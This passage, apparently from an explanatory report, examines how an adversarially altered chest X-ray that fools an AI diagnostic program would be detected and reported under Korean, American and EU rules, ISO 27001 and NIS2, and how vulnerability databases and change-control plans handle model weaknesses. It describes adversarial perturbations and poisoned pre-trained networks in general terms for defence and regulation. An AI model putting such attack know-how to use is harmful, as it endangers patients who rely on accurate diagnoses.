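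The hospital would do better to investigate individual misses. With only about two a week, software could check each missed image's pixels against the hash recorded at capture, and staff would look further only if they didn't match. This would catch the altered X-ray of the man with chest pain the first time, provided the hospital had kept the hash and a radiologist's reading had revealed the miss. A screening program that works without a clinician doesn't get that reading.

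### What the regulations count as reportable

If the hospital discovers the alteration, the rules differ on who else must be told. A July 2026 study by Jung and Son compared ten documents, two from Korea, four from the United States and four from the EU, using the latest versions available on 7 March 2026. Each author separately sorted the documents' contents into definitions, requirements before sale and requirements after sale, and the two then discussed their differences. They compared the rules by function rather than legal form, so that they could compare an American guidance document with a European one that had the same purpose.

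They found that all three systems aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that the systems are most fragmented after a device goes on sale. Their table of reporting rules gives these triggers:

| Place | Harm that triggers a device report | Reports of security incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Death or a life-threatening condition, a new or longer hospital stay, lasting disability, or a birth defect | Manufacturers must report electronic intrusion to the ministry, health care providers and users; reports by health care providers are voluntary |
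| United States | A life-threatening injury or illness, permanent damage, or treatment needed to prevent permanent damage | Voluntary, unless the incident also meets the rules on harm or on corrections and removals |
| EU | An incident that led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious decline in health or a serious public health threat | Voluntary for the device; mandatory for some organisations under the NIS2 Directive |

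American and European reporting rules both depend on harm to a patient, but the harm can be hypothetical, which the table understates. The European definition explicitly includes incidents that "might have led" to serious harm. The American regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, also requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, a requirement the table omits.

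The study has other limits. Jung and Son interviewed nobody and counted no incidents, so they can't say how often hospitals or manufacturers fail to report. Much of their material is draft or non-binding guidance, and the reporting rules come mostly from outside the ten core documents. For instance, both Korean documents among the ten concern applications for approval, while the intrusion rule comes from a law and a separate notice of April 2025.

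### One altered X-ray under three sets of rules

As long as everyone believes the program made an ordinary mistake, probably no one will report the altered X-ray as an attack. Suppose instead that the hospital compares the hashes the next day, finds the alteration and tells the manufacturer.

In the United States, the hospital would probably have no duty to report to the FDA, because the delay didn't kill or seriously injure the man. The manufacturer would have to decide whether there was a malfunction. The program is meant to flag collapsed lungs and failed to flag one, and the same failure could kill the next patient. The manufacturer could argue that the program worked as designed on the file it received, but treating the failure as reportable seems safer, because the FDA gives delayed diagnosis as an example of how a cyber incident can harm patients. If the manufacturer then changed the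 program to reduce the risk, it might also have to report the correction.

The case for a report is stronger in the EU because the man might have died. However, European device law defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or a deterioration in a device's performance, so the manufacturer could raise the same argument there. The manufacturer must also report significant increases in less serious incidents, which Jung and Son call trend reporting, but one altered X-ray would not amount to such an increase.

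Korea has the most direct rule. Its Digital Medical Products Act took effect on 24 January 2025, according to Chung, Shin and Shin (2026). Jung and Son explain that the Act defines electronic intrusion as any act that affects a digital device's safety, efficacy or performance through methods such as hacking or viruses. The altered X-ray seems to fit this definition, since the intruder hacked the PACS and the program's performance suffered. The manufacturer would have to report it even though the man recovered.

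Even so, the Korean hospital might never report the attack to the ministry and the manufacturer, because doing so is voluntary, and the manufacturer can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about. Incidents that start outside the device go to the Korea Internet & Security Agency instead, so the hospital might treat this as a PACS break-in and report it only there. Asia Business Daily's *Cyber Intrusion Correction Order Noncompliance Subject to Up to 30 Million KRW* describes another deadline, under Korea's general network law, of 24 hours after an organisation recognises an intrusion.

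The Act also requires manufacturers and importers to actively monitor and deal with vulnerabilities to electronic intrusion, according to *Digital Healthcare 2025* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Jung and Son expect duties this broad to be hard to carry out in full. The three experts Chung and colleagues interviewed in July 2025 were generally positive about the law, but the study found a lack of detailed evaluation criteria and a risk of confusion in practice.

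Even when an attack is reported, the report can be hard to find. Jung and Son cite earlier studies of American and Australian databases which found that device reports use broad codes such as "computer software problem". A report about the altered X-ray would share that code with reports of crashes and display faults, and a regulator could tell them apart only if someone had described the attack in the text.

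### Records that stay in the hospital

ISO 27001 does not require harm for an event to count as a security incident. Staff must have a way to report suspicious events (control 6.8), and the organisation assesses each event to decide whether it is an incident (5.25), responds to it (5.26), learns from it (5.27) and preserves evidence (5.28). If the hospital had adopted these controls, it would record the misuse of a PACS account whether or not the man was hurt, as well as a login by an intruder who changed nothing.

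ISO 27001's incident controls serve the organisation that runs them. Control 5.5 requires it to keep in contact with relevant authorities, but the standard creates no general duty to send incident records to a device regulator or a supplier. The certification body doesn't pass them on either. A hospital may also want to keep these records private, because they can contain patients' details, expose weak points in its network or help someone sue it.

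But often nobody would realise that the manufacturer needed the record. The IT department might know that someone misused an account at 14:10 and reset the password. The radiology department might know that the program missed a collapsed lung at 14:12 and attribute the miss to the model. Each department's own record would look complete and unremarkable. According to Jung and Son, security staff and clinical risk managers in a hospital rarely share a route for escalating problems, and manufacturers have similar divisions between their regulatory, quality, security and AI engineering teams.

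Jung and Son propose that hospitals set up permanent committees of clinicians, engineers, security staff and risk managers to review such cases. The hospital would report an event to the national cybersecurity agency and, together with the manufacturer, flag any conditions that fall outside the device's plan. They cite the 1992 American mammography quality law, which is unrelated to cybersecurity, as a precedent for expert review at individual hospitals and clinics. The reports would be voluntary, and nobody has tested the proposal. A hospital could get part of the benefit sooner with a purchase contract that requires each side to tell the other about suspected tampering.

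### What NIS2 adds

The NIS2 Directive, (EU) 2022/2555, sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in important sectors, including health care and the manufacture of medical devices. It generally covers medium-sized and larger ones, and each member state puts it into national law. Hospitals and manufacturers within its scope must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents to a national authority or computer emergency team. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

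An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people, even if nobody has been injured. An intrusion that gave someone write access to the PACS would probably be significant, since the intruder could have altered thousands of images. But a hospital that found one altered X-ray and assumed it was an isolated case might decide that the incident was not significant.

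The hospital's NIS2 report goes to a cybersecurity body, and the directive doesn't expressly require the hospital to tell the maker of every device that read the altered image. The manufacturer has its own NIS2 reporting duties, for example if someone steals the model's weights from its servers, but the device regulator may not see that report either. A data protection authority might receive a third report, because EU law treats the unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach.

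Regulators can act before anyone is hurt if they learn of a weakness. Jung and Son give the example of two Medtronic insulin pump models. In June 2019 the FDA and Medtronic warned that someone nearby could change the pumps' settings by radio and recommended replacing older devices, although there were no confirmed injuries.

### Can a vulnerability database describe a model's weakness?

The insulin pump warning named specific products and their flaw, much as public vulnerability databases do. An entry in the main international list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), typically identifies a product, the affected versions and what an attacker could do. A hospital can check the entry against a device's software bill of materials and install the corrected version.

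An entry such as "version 3.2 can be fooled by adversarial images" would be much less useful, because the same is true of version 3.3 and of competing products. A companion list of general weakness types has a category for recognition software that handles adversarial inputs badly. The category gives people a name for the problem, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether one chest X-ray program is more fragile than another.

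Some weaknesses in models are specific enough for an entry. A poisoned pre-trained network is a particular file with its own hash, so manufacturers could check whether they had built on it. A universal perturbation that makes one version of a model miss most collapsed lungs might also qualify, especially if retraining stopped it from working. A useful entry would have to give the model version, the attacker's knowledge, the size of the change and the loss of sensitivity. It should not include the pattern itself, because attackers could use it directly.

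A general severity score would need a clinical explanation as well, because the harm depends on whether a radiologist also reads the image. Jung and Son recommend shared categories that would let device regulators and cybersecurity agencies exchange reports of weaknesses and near misses.

### Retraining under an approved change plan

A manufacturer that learns of a weakness may want to retrain the model, and in the United States it may be able to do so without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes for the agency to review in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes. Brown and Szewczyk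 (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that quality-system and labelling duties still apply, and that some changes still need a new submission.

An approved plan for retraining a model can shorten the time that hospitals use a vulnerable version. If the plan allows retraining on new X-rays and on adversarial versions of them, the manufacturer could respond to an attack without waiting for another review. If the plan covers only retraining on ordinary X-rays, it might not allow adversarial training.

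The same route can also introduce a weakness. In an invented example, the current model flags 900 of 1,000 collapsed lungs without an attack and 820 when an attacker who knows its weights changes each pixel by one grey level. A retrained model flags 920 without an attack but only 700 under the same attack. If the plan only requires that sensitivity on ordinary X-rays not fall, the new model passes and goes to every hospital. The manufacturer could prevent this by including attack tests in the plan and limiting how much worse the results may become. Jung and Son suggest that the plan should include the manufacturer's threat model, so that others can inspect its security assumptions.

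An unnoticed attack could prompt the retraining. If a clinic's altered X-rays caused more false alarms, the manufacturer might blame a change in patients or equipment and retrain the model to suit the new images. The false alarms might fall for a while, but the clinic could then develop new alterations. Before treating a change in performance as natural, the manufacturer should check the images against their hashes where it can, and look at which senders they came from. It should also keep the old weights after the update, because an investigator would need them to reproduce the score of 0.39.
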